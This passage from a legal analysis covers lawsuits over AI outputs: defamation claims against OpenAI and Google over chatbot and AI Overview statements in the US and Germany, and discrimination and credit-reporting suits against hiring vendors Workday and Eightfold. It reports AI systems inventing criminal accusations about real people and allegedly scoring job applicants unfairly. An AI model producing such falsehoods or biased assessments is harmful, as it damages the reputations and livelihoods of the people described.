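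The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had repeatedly shown him warnings that it could be inaccurate, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he did not believe the accusation. According to OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn, Walters also lost because he could not prove even negligence by OpenAI and could not recover damages.

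The case offers only limited support for relying on warnings. The only reader in question was a journalist who disbelieved the claim and checked it, which nobody did for "Heat Index", so the error went no further. If he had believed and printed it, Walters could have pointed to many more readers and possibly sued a newspaper. The decision also comes from a state trial court, so judges elsewhere need not follow it.

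### American claims against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it has readers who believed a false statement about it, which Walters lacked. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. Executives found the claim in AI-written text at the top of Google's results, and the search box suggested a settlement when they typed the company's name. They tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, and sued in March 2025.

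The text came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google had linked to many sources, but the complaint, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, alleges that none of them contained the accusation. If that is right, a customer who followed every link would have found no page that confirmed the accusation or plainly denied it.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the company's case as much stronger because of its provable losses. But in January 2026, ten months after the suit began, the parties were still fighting over which court should hear it. A federal judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case out of Minnesota state court, but did not address whether Google had defamed anyone.

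Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got somewhat further with a suit over Google's chatbots. He had sued over another company's chatbot in April 2025 and settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026). His complaint against Google, filed that October, lists 22 outputs from a period of about two months, including invented accusations of rape and a shooting. Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026. When ruling on such a motion, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the decision lets the case continue without establishing that Google is liable.

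Starbuck and Google dispute how many people saw the accusations. Starbuck relies on a chatbot output that put the number at 2,843,917 users. Google replied that the figure is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case is that its AI produces falsehoods about him. Google is surely right that the figure is unreliable, but it is also best able to supply a better one, and the next stage of the lawsuit may require it to look for one.

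Starbuck says he began complaining publicly in December 2023. By his account, a Google employee corresponded with him for two months, wrote that she had been unable to help, and resigned. He later sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. These complaints could support a claim of actual malice, but the system kept producing new accusations, and Google may argue that it did not know about later falsehoods just because he had reported earlier ones. The court had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they covered.

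Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued Google in 2026 over an AI Overview that falsely linked him to criminal offences. He alleges that it cost him a concert. The summary no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal.

### German courts treat the summary as Google's own words

German plaintiffs have obtained orders against Google much faster. In January 2026, two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google's search box suggested searching for their business together with the German word for "scam", and that this search produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". The overview, whose first source was a law firm's warning about someone else, described the publishers as known for dubious practices and linked them to companies they had no connection to.

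Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up similar claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

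Google had argued that it was only showing third parties' information and so had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results because a search engine cannot investigate every page it finds, and because people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich judges held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. They found that Google's system had written new statements in its own words and structure, and that Google could compare these with the pages they drew on. They also found that people could use the internet without the feature.

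The judges also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the accusation. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood might have nobody to sue. The court avoided that outcome by treating the summary as Google's own statement. It did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained.

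TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports, citing Reuters, that Google disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal. Google said the case involved narrow, specific errors. The order is preliminary, and a higher court could rule differently.

The Aachen Regional Court has since followed the Munich court. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer describes the case of a doctor who discovered on 28 August 2026 that AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine that writes full answers, attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to him. Google refused two requests to remove the claim, and the court prohibited the claim on 24 September. The judges remarked that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

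Not every German plaintiff wins. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court refused to grant an order to a group of plastic surgeons because it found that the AI Overview was not false when read in full, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court held that Google merely creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content in such summaries, according to Beckmann's *LG Berlin II* (2026). That was a trade mark case, brought by a perfume maker whose products the summaries compared with cheap imitations, so it does not contradict Munich on defamation. But the two courts disagree about how much of a summary is Google's own work.

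### Whether warnings and links are enough

Platforms argue that they warn users about errors and give them a way to check. Google attaches links to the sections of an AI Overview, and its help pages say that AI responses may include mistakes. In Munich, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust such text blindly.

This defense worked for OpenAI in Georgia but failed for Google in Munich, partly because the readers differed. The journalist in Walters had seen the warnings and disbelieved the text, whereas the Munich judges considered an ordinary person glancing at a search page. They compared that person to someone who reads only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges also noted that a summary would save users very little time if they had to check every link before believing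 it.

The legal tests differed too. Walters had to prove fault because he sought damages, while the German plaintiffs sought orders to stop the statements, which don't require proof of fault. The orders they won did not compensate them for lost business. Wolf River is seeking such compensation, and its case has taken far longer.

Google told the Munich court that liability for AI summaries would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. A duty to check every summary in advance might well be expensive, but having to compare a disputed sentence with its sources after a complaint is a much smaller burden. Both German plaintiffs had asked for little more than that.

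A warning doesn't solve the main problem for publishers, because readers still don't know which summaries are wrong, and the BBC's name stays on all of them. Signed provenance data on the BBC's original story would not have carried over to a new sentence written by the phone. Apple's italics and settings-screen warning may make some readers more careful, but someone glancing at a locked phone will probably not read past the summary.

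The publisher's legal position is also weak. The German orders protect people and companies that a summary accused, but a summary that misreports the BBC may not accuse the BBC of anything. A publisher could try to sue over the use of its name instead, but if other courts adopt the Berlin reasoning, the platform could answer that it was not using the name in its own commercial communication.

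## Mobley v. Workday: suing the supplier of a hiring tool

Job applicants marked down by an AI tool usually see only a rejection email, and may never learn that the employer used such a tool or who supplied it. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs and got none of them, sued Workday, a supplier whose software handles hiring for thousands of employers. His lawsuit is testing whether a vendor is liable for discrimination in hiring decisions that its customers say they make themselves. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

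### How an application passes through Workday's software

An applicant typically finds a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn, follows a link to the employer's website, and applies there through Workday's platform by opening an account and uploading a résumé. Workday stores the file, but the employer owns the information in it and decides which Workday features will examine it.

Of the three features in dispute, Candidate Skills Match is Workday's own, while Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Each feature passes its results to the employer's recruiters. Workday said in a 2025 court brief that employers can also set their own rules and add tests from other companies.

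| Feature | What it does | What the employer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the applicant's skills with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", if it can score it | Whether to switch it on, and what to do with the label |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits the job's requirements | Whether to switch it on, its settings, and what to do with the result |
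| Fetch | Suggests past applicants for new openings | Whether to switch it on, its settings, and whom to contact |
| Employer's own rules | Reject everyone who gives a certain answer, such as refusing to relocate | The rule, the wording of the rejection email and when it goes out |
| Tests from other companies | Show recruiters an applicant's test score | Whether to require a test, and which one |

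An applicant who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether Workday's software gave them a low score, the employer's rule excluded people who would not relocate, or a recruiter read the résumé and preferred somebody else, because all three can lead to the same email.

### Why Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety, depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Judge Rita Lin summarised his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). He says that every company he applied to through Workday since 2017 turned him down, including Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing a similar job on contract, and Unum, which rejected him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

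Workday disputes much of this. According to its brief, Mobley testified that he had records or memories of only 20 of the rejections.

His surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. A plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. Mobley would have had difficulty proving such a claim against any one employer, because a single rejection is very weak evidence of a disparity and the employer could have answered that it had found a better candidate. The pattern in his rejections appears only across employers, all of which used Workday. Judge Lin compared his record to a single employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

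The federal laws on hiring discrimination apply to "employers" and "employment agencies", and Workday said it was neither.

### How a software vendor can count as an employer

Mobley sued in February 2023. On 19 January 2024 Judge Lin dismissed his complaint but allowed him to rewrite it. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a chronology of the case, says she found that the complaint did not contain enough to treat Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent, and did not adequately identify a practice that caused a disparity.

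Mobley filed a more detailed complaint the next month. In April the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him. On 12 July 2024 Judge Lin let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

She rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency. Under the statutes, that term covers only businesses that "procure" employees, that is, find people for jobs or jobs for people. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday had no contact with him until he decided to apply.

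The agent theory succeeded. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and in law an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. Judge Lin relied on rulings by federal appeals courts that an agent can be liable when an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do. In one of those cases, an outside administrator whose retirement benefit calculations favoured men was liable because it had taken over responsibility for the benefits from the employer.

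Screening applicants is also traditionally the employer's job. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying criteria that employers had chosen. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés in an office. If the law treated them differently, she reasoned, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

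The theory does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. The same is true of a company whose email service delivers the rejections.

Judge Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyers agreed that an employer who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be, and Judge Lin called this "the very gap" that the agent theory exists to fill.

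The gap in Mobley's own case is narrower. In the same order, the judge dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Disparate impact claims require no such intent, so an employer that innocently used a biased tool could still be liable. Without the agent theory, though, Mobley would lose a practical way to bring the rejections together in one case.

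### Workday's reply that customers make the decisions

Workday compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word, a standard product that customers buy and use as they like. It says that it performs no service on their behalf and that employers can review every application individually. Some employers do, while others sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group, or look only at applicants recommended by someone they know. Workday also says that its software never rejects anyone on its own and that automatic rejections follow rules the employer set.

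The rejection email was sent at 1:50 in the morning, which suggests that no person read the application just beforehand, but a simple rule about relocation or permission to work could produce the same email without any AI.

It is a weaker answer to the claim that Workday influences decisions. Workday told the court that it does not "recommend" applicants, although its website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". A recruiter with 500 applications might read only those that Candidate Skills Match labels "strong". The recruiter would formally reject the others, but the label would have determined which applicants had a chance. The early rulings could not settle whether recruiters work this way, because judges at that stage accept a plaintiff's plausible allegations.

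### Whether employers control a tool they cannot inspect

Two weeks before Judge Lin accepted the agent theory, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. This gave Workday a possible new defence. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April the president ordered agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. These changes would weaken the agent theory if it rested on the EEOC's view of the law.

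Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that it never did. Congress used the word "agent" without defining it, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that such a word keeps its settled meaning from the common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which leads them back to the same definition. Chang is persuasive on this point because Judge Lin relied on the wording of the statutes and on earlier cases.

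But the common-law definition includes control, which is the harder part of Chang's argument. An employer cannot look inside Workday's scoring system or supervise it as it works. Judge Lin had remarked that nobody alleged that customers had "tight control" of Workday's tools. She treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable, since suing the customers would not be enough. Under the common-law definition, the same fact could be a reason to treat Workday as an independent contractor and not an agent.

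Chang replies that a right to control is enough for agency, even if the employer rarely uses it. Someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgement. An employer can end its contract with Workday, switch features off, change their settings, check the results and overrule any of them.

Of these powers, the ability to end the contract is weak evidence of control, because any customer has it, including the customer of the email service that Judge Lin said was not an agent. The ability to check results is better evidence, because an employer doesn't need to understand the scoring to find out whether applicants over 40 get "low" more often than younger ones. An employer that finds a disparity can switch the feature off, but it cannot correct the scoring.

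Workday's defence also helps Chang, because the more Workday stresses that customers configure its software and can ignore the results, the easier it is to argue that they have the right to control it. Workday's better argument is that customers never handed over the decision.

To decide when they have, Chang proposes looking at how much weight the vendor's output carries. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees them, but not if it supplies a searchable database of candidates or publishes a model for employers to run themselves. Tools that make recommendations fall in between, and whether their vendors are agents depends on whether recruiters almost always follow the recommendations. Plaintiffs could cite advertisements that promise to cut screening time, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. Chang puts the vendor Eightfold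 in this middle group, and notes that the applicants suing it relied on a credit-reporting law instead of the agent theory.

Chang treats Workday as a vendor that rejects applicants by itself, an allegation Workday denies. If Workday is right, Candidate Skills Match counts as a recommendation tool. Workday could then be an agent of an employer that follows its labels closely, but not of one that ignores them. Chang's test would therefore help Workday argue that a court cannot decide thousands of applicants' claims together.

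### How the age claim grew into a group action

In February 2025 Mobley asked to notify other older applicants so that they could join his claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Judge Lin agreed on 16 May in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A collective action of this kind includes only people who sign up. Preliminary certification allows the court to notify people who might join, and the judge examines the evidence more strictly later.

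The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Judge Lin defined that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received that result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant. An applicant whom an employer excluded using only its own criteria does not qualify.

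She left open whether any label below "strong" counts as a denial. A "low" label could count, but "good" is harder to classify.

Workday objected that employers use its software in too many different ways for the claims to be handled in one case. Judge Lin answered that all members of the collective shared the question of whether the AI system had a disparate impact on older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its results. She also said that applicants did not have to be qualified to seek an order stopping the practice, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still affect who receives damages.

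In July 2025 the court added applicants processed by Spotlight and Fetch to the group that could join the suit. According to Chang, every customer's applicants count unless Workday proves that it sent that customer no scores or rankings, or that the customer left the AI features out of its screening. The court approved a notice plan in December, and applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR Radio's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

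#### Were 1.1 billion applications rejected or processed?

Accounts of the case often mention 1.1 billion applications but disagree about what happened to them. Chang says Workday "processed" them, while Judge Lin's May 2025 order quotes Workday as saying that 1.1 billion "were rejected".

Both versions come from Workday's brief. Its lawyers started with Mobley's figures for 2023, when employers using Workday received 266 million applications and made 24 million job offers. Subtracting the offers and extending the result to the whole period gives about 1.1 billion rejections. But the same passage cites a sworn statement from a Workday employee that customers *received* more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. Some of those applications led to jobs, so "received" is safer than "rejected".

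The figure is also a poor measure of the collective's size, because one person can send hundreds of applications, many applicants are under 40, and many employers never switched on the AI features. Judge Lin similarly said that Workday's estimate did not account for the limits in her definition.

### Whether the age law protects applicants

Workday's more basic objection was that the age law allows employees, but not job applicants, to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, in 2016 and 2019, but their decisions do not bind courts in California. Judge Lin had rejected the argument in 2024, relying on a 2017 decision from her own district.

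Workday tried again in January 2026, arguing that the 2017 decision had depended on deference to the EEOC and was no longer good law after *Loper Bright*. On 6 March Judge Lin again held that the law covers applicants. According to Chang, the judge found that the earlier decision did not depend on such deference. The order attracted a lot of attention, but the lawyer Bussing summed up its effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

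On 27 March, Workday sought an early appeal on the question of who can bring the age claim. The request failed in July 2026, so no appeals court has yet ruled on that question in this case. The age claim could therefore fail on appeal even if the agent theory survives. Chang's defence of the theory would not answer Workday's objection, because it concerns only who can be sued.

### Direct liability under California law

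California law gives the plaintiffs a way to sue that does not depend on either federal question. *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) concerned a company that medically screened people with job offers. The California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act for its own part in hiring if it is a business with at least five employees.

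Mobley's California claim failed in 2024 because he accused Workday of helping employers to discriminate but did not identify an employer that had done so or show that Workday knew about it. The *Raines* approach solves this problem by letting a plaintiff focus on what Workday itself did.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss the California claims. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she considered Workday's headquarters in the state a sufficient basis for them. The law can therefore cover what Workday does in California even if the applicant lives and applies elsewhere, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. But the judge struck out a new race-based theory and a theory that Workday was a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

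*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), a trade publication report, called the ruling a warning that personnel managers should not ignore. The warning is mainly about who can be sued, since Judge Lin had not yet decided whether the tools treat anyone unfairly. The plaintiffs later filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday denied all liability.

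### Who has the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software scored older and younger applicants and what happened to them afterwards. Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and employers had the applicants' records. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday produce the bias tests or the employers' records.

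She held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests, including their data, code and results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood list her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*: Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

The plaintiffs argued that data scientists' code was not legal advice, and that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". They also pointed out that Workday had shown its 2023 tests of Spotlight to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler did not accept these arguments. She held that merely mentioning that the tests existed did not oblige Workday to reveal them.

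Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, recommends the arrangement as a model for other companies. It also warns that a company may lose the privilege if it uses favourable results to defend itself in court. Workday can say that the plaintiffs lack proof of bias, but if it says its own tests found none, it may have to produce those tests. While the privilege holds, a vendor can tell customers that it tests for bias, but applicants have no way to learn the results.

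The applicants' records were unavailable for a different reason. A party to a lawsuit must produce documents that it possesses or controls, and under Workday's contract, customers own their content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The contract allows Workday to hand over a customer's data under a court order, and in May 2025 Judge Lin had expected this exception to help in sending notices to applicants. Judge Beeler found that the exception did not give Workday control of the data, because it did not give Workday the right to obtain the data whenever it wanted.

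The plaintiffs had also sent subpoenas to third parties, but some replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday, while Workday said the data belonged to its customers. Each had a plausible reason to refuse, and the applicants were left without the records that could show whether they had been wronged. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

She did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these reports could show whether Workday knew of possible disparities. The reports are a poor substitute for applicants' records because they describe people who got jobs. The standard federal form counts employees by race, sex and type of job but not by age, so it helps little with the age claim.

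The plaintiffs challenged the decision, but on 24 June Judge Lin called it "well-reasoned" and left it in place, according to Houston Harbaugh.

### The November 2026 fight over certification

The age claim is a collective action, which people must sign up to join, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Those classes could include people who never signed up.

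In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that two companies built the three features with different training data, and that each employer configures them differently. It therefore argues that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

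This is similar to the argument that failed in May 2025, but Judge Lin must now look at the evidence. Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to say what caused the rejections. If so, this is a serious weakness, because a disparate-impact claim requires proof of both a disparity and its cause.

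The ages are missing partly because of the dispute over records. In 2025 Judge Lin suggested that graduation years or work experience could stand in for age, but the obvious place to find that information is in employers' files. Workday can rightly point out that the plaintiffs have not proved their case, but the lack of age data is not evidence that its tools are fair.

According to figures Workday drew from the plaintiffs' own statements, they had applied to 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the plaintiffs reported the same outcome from both groups, either rejection or silence. In 2024 Judge Lin could infer that Workday's tools might explain Mobley's rejections because every employer used its platform. That reasoning got the case started, but the platform is a much weaker link if fewer than one in five of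 the employers in these statements used the features.

The comparison still cannot show that the features had no effect. By Mobley's figures, employers made about one offer for every 11 applications in 2023, so most people can expect a rejection whether or not software has scored them. A tool could make an older applicant's chances somewhat worse, and rejection would still be the most likely result with or without it. A proper test would measure the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants, and compare that gap at employers with the features on and employers with them off.

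Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, everyone who joined it would have to pursue the age claim alone. Most would first have to find out whether Workday's software had scored them, and the employer and Workday might each tell them to ask the other.

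## Hiring laws that require someone to be named

Most applicants never find out which company's software scored them, so they can't question that company. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two California job applicants, argue that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) already entitles them to know. On 20 January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to more than a hundred employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. They say that Eightfold's score is a "consumer report", much like a credit report, and that the company must follow the same rules as credit bureaus. This claim doesn't require them to prove that the software is biased or that Eightfold acted as the employers' agent, as Mobley is trying to prove about Workday. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, this could be the first lawsuit to apply the law to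 an AI tool.

"I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told The New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review.

### How Eightfold scores an applicant

The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, describes the software mostly from Eightfold's own publications. Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and shows the employer a ranked list. A language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job description to find similar work under different titles. The software then calculates how well the applicant's skills and seniority fit the job, and how much the applicant resembles people who have done it well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, uses these features to make a prediction.

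The plaintiffs say employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants. Eightfold says the score measures a person's fit with one job and is not a grade of the person.

### The steps between a report and a rejection

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates "consumer reporting agencies", companies that are paid to assemble or evaluate information about people regularly and supply reports on them to others. The reports need not concern debts. Information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life also counts if an employer will use it to decide whether to hire them. For such reports, the Act sets out a sequence:

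1. The employer tells the applicant, in a document about nothing else, that it will obtain a report, and the applicant gives permission.
2. The employer certifies to the reporting company that it has done so, that it will follow the later steps, and that it will not use the report to break discrimination law. Without this certificate, the company may not supply the report.
3. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer gives them a copy and a description of their rights.
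4. After the rejection, the employer sends a notice with the reporting company's name, address and telephone number.
5. The applicant can ask the company for the information it holds and where it came from, and can dispute errors. The company must investigate, correct what is wrong and tell the employer.

Kistler says that she went through none of these steps. She has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. On 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal and was not invited to interview for either. The only sign of Eightfold was "eightfold.ai/careers" in the application form's web address. An attentive applicant might have worked out from this who ran the form, but not that anyone was scoring her.

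Suppose Eightfold's software had misread Kistler's résumé and missed ten of those 19 years. If the Act applies and both companies had followed it, she would have known before the scoring that PayPal was getting a report on her. PayPal would have had to send her the report before turning her down, so she could have seen the missing years while the job was still open. The final notice would have given her Eightfold's telephone number. Eightfold would then have had to look into the mistake and report the correction to PayPal, which could no longer say it didn't know about the mistake.

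Under California's own law on consumer reports, passed in 1975, applicants would have learned Eightfold's name sooner. The law requires the first disclosure to identify the reporting company and give its contact details and website, whereas the federal Act does not require a name until later. An applicant who has the name at the start can ask questions even if the employer, like many, never sends a rejection.

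The certificate in the second step is the most useful part for a chain of companies, because it gives the vendor a reason to check on the employer. The Act also lets an applicant demand information directly from the company that made the report, whereas the applicants in the Workday case have had to go to court for it. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold never obtained certificates, but they infer this because Kistler received no disclosures. PayPal could have signed a certificate and then ignored it, in which case more of the blame would be PayPal's, though the lawsuit names only Eightfold as a defendant.

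The sequence would not tell Kistler why she was rejected. The final notice must say that the reporting company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The right to dispute errors also works better for facts than for predictions. Eightfold could restore ten missing years, but if it gave her a 2.5 from correct facts, she would have trouble showing that the score was an error. PayPal could also read the corrected report and still prefer someone else.

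A breach can still be expensive. The National Law Review puts the federal damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and the California law sets damages at $10,000 or the person's actual loss, whichever is greater. Fixed sums help applicants because hardly anyone can prove that a missing notice kept them from getting a job.

### Whether a score is a consumer report

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that the Act does not cover its software, which employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

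The two sides disagree about where the data comes from. Eightfold says it works with information that candidates share on purpose or that its customers provide. According to Eightfold's privacy policy, which the complaint cites, the company also takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold gathered Kistler's social media profiles, location and browsing activity, but they allege this "upon information and belief", which means they don't yet have direct evidence.

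Both accounts could be partly true if Eightfold uses strangers' careers to train its model and then scores Kistler from her own résumé. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, addressed that possibility in 2024 guidance, which said that a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm for employers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. As Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out, this did not change the Act, so the court has to interpret its wording without the agency's guidance.

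Those words favour the plaintiffs in one respect, because the Act covers "assembling or evaluating", and scoring someone is a way of evaluating them even if nobody has compiled a dossier. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that the software labels applicants with phrases such as "team player" and "introvert". Those labels describe personal characteristics in the ordinary sense.

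Eightfold's better argument is that if PayPal evaluates its own applicants with a program it has licensed, no outside company has reported on anyone. Workday makes a similar argument when it compares its product to Microsoft Word. But Eightfold runs its software as a service and, according to the plaintiffs, keeps applicants' data to score other people for other employers. If the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold looks less like the maker of a word processor and more like a credit bureau.

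An earlier case helps Eightfold a little. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed a similar claim about LinkedIn's "Reference Searches", holding that the results were not consumer reports. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015) explains that the feature showed recruiters people in their own network who had worked at the same company as an applicant at the same time. But those results led recruiters to people who might have an opinion of the applicant, while Eightfold's score is itself an assessment.

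TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that applying decades-old law in this way would stretch developers' responsibility too far, and that legislators should settle the matter. The Act's age is a weak objection. The complaint quotes a speaker in Congress in 1970 who worried that computers would reduce a person's life to "impersonal 'blips'" and make that person unemployable. Whether the definitions fit Eightfold's business is a fair question, but it doesn't depend on the Act's age.

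Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case about a month later, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### Newer laws and where they put the duty

If Kistler loses, applicants will depend more on laws written for automated hiring. These place the duty on different companies and reveal different things.

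| Law | Who must act | What the applicant learns | Who enforces it | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | The employer and the scoring company | Who made the report and what it contains | Applicants in court, and federal agencies | Companies that supply the scoring company |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | That a tool is in use, and the results of its bias audit | A city department | The vendor |
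| California's 2025 employment rules | The employer and its agents | Nothing before a dispute | A state department, and applicants in court | A vendor that is not an agent |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | The employer, with information from the developer | The tool's trade name, and what data it uses (from October 2027) | The state attorney general, for the notices | Suppliers behind the named tool |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Businesses that use automated tools for important decisions | That such a tool is in use (from January 2027) | The state attorney general | A company that gives notice but does not test for bias |

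### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires an employer to have an independent auditor test its automated hiring tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The audit covers race and sex but not age, so it would not have tested for the disparity that the 15,000 people in the Workday collective allege. The notice does not have to name the vendor, and the law gives the vendor no duties.

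The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. These fines depend on someone noticing the violation. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The city had misrouted complaints, and the department had reviewed employers' published audits only superficially. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

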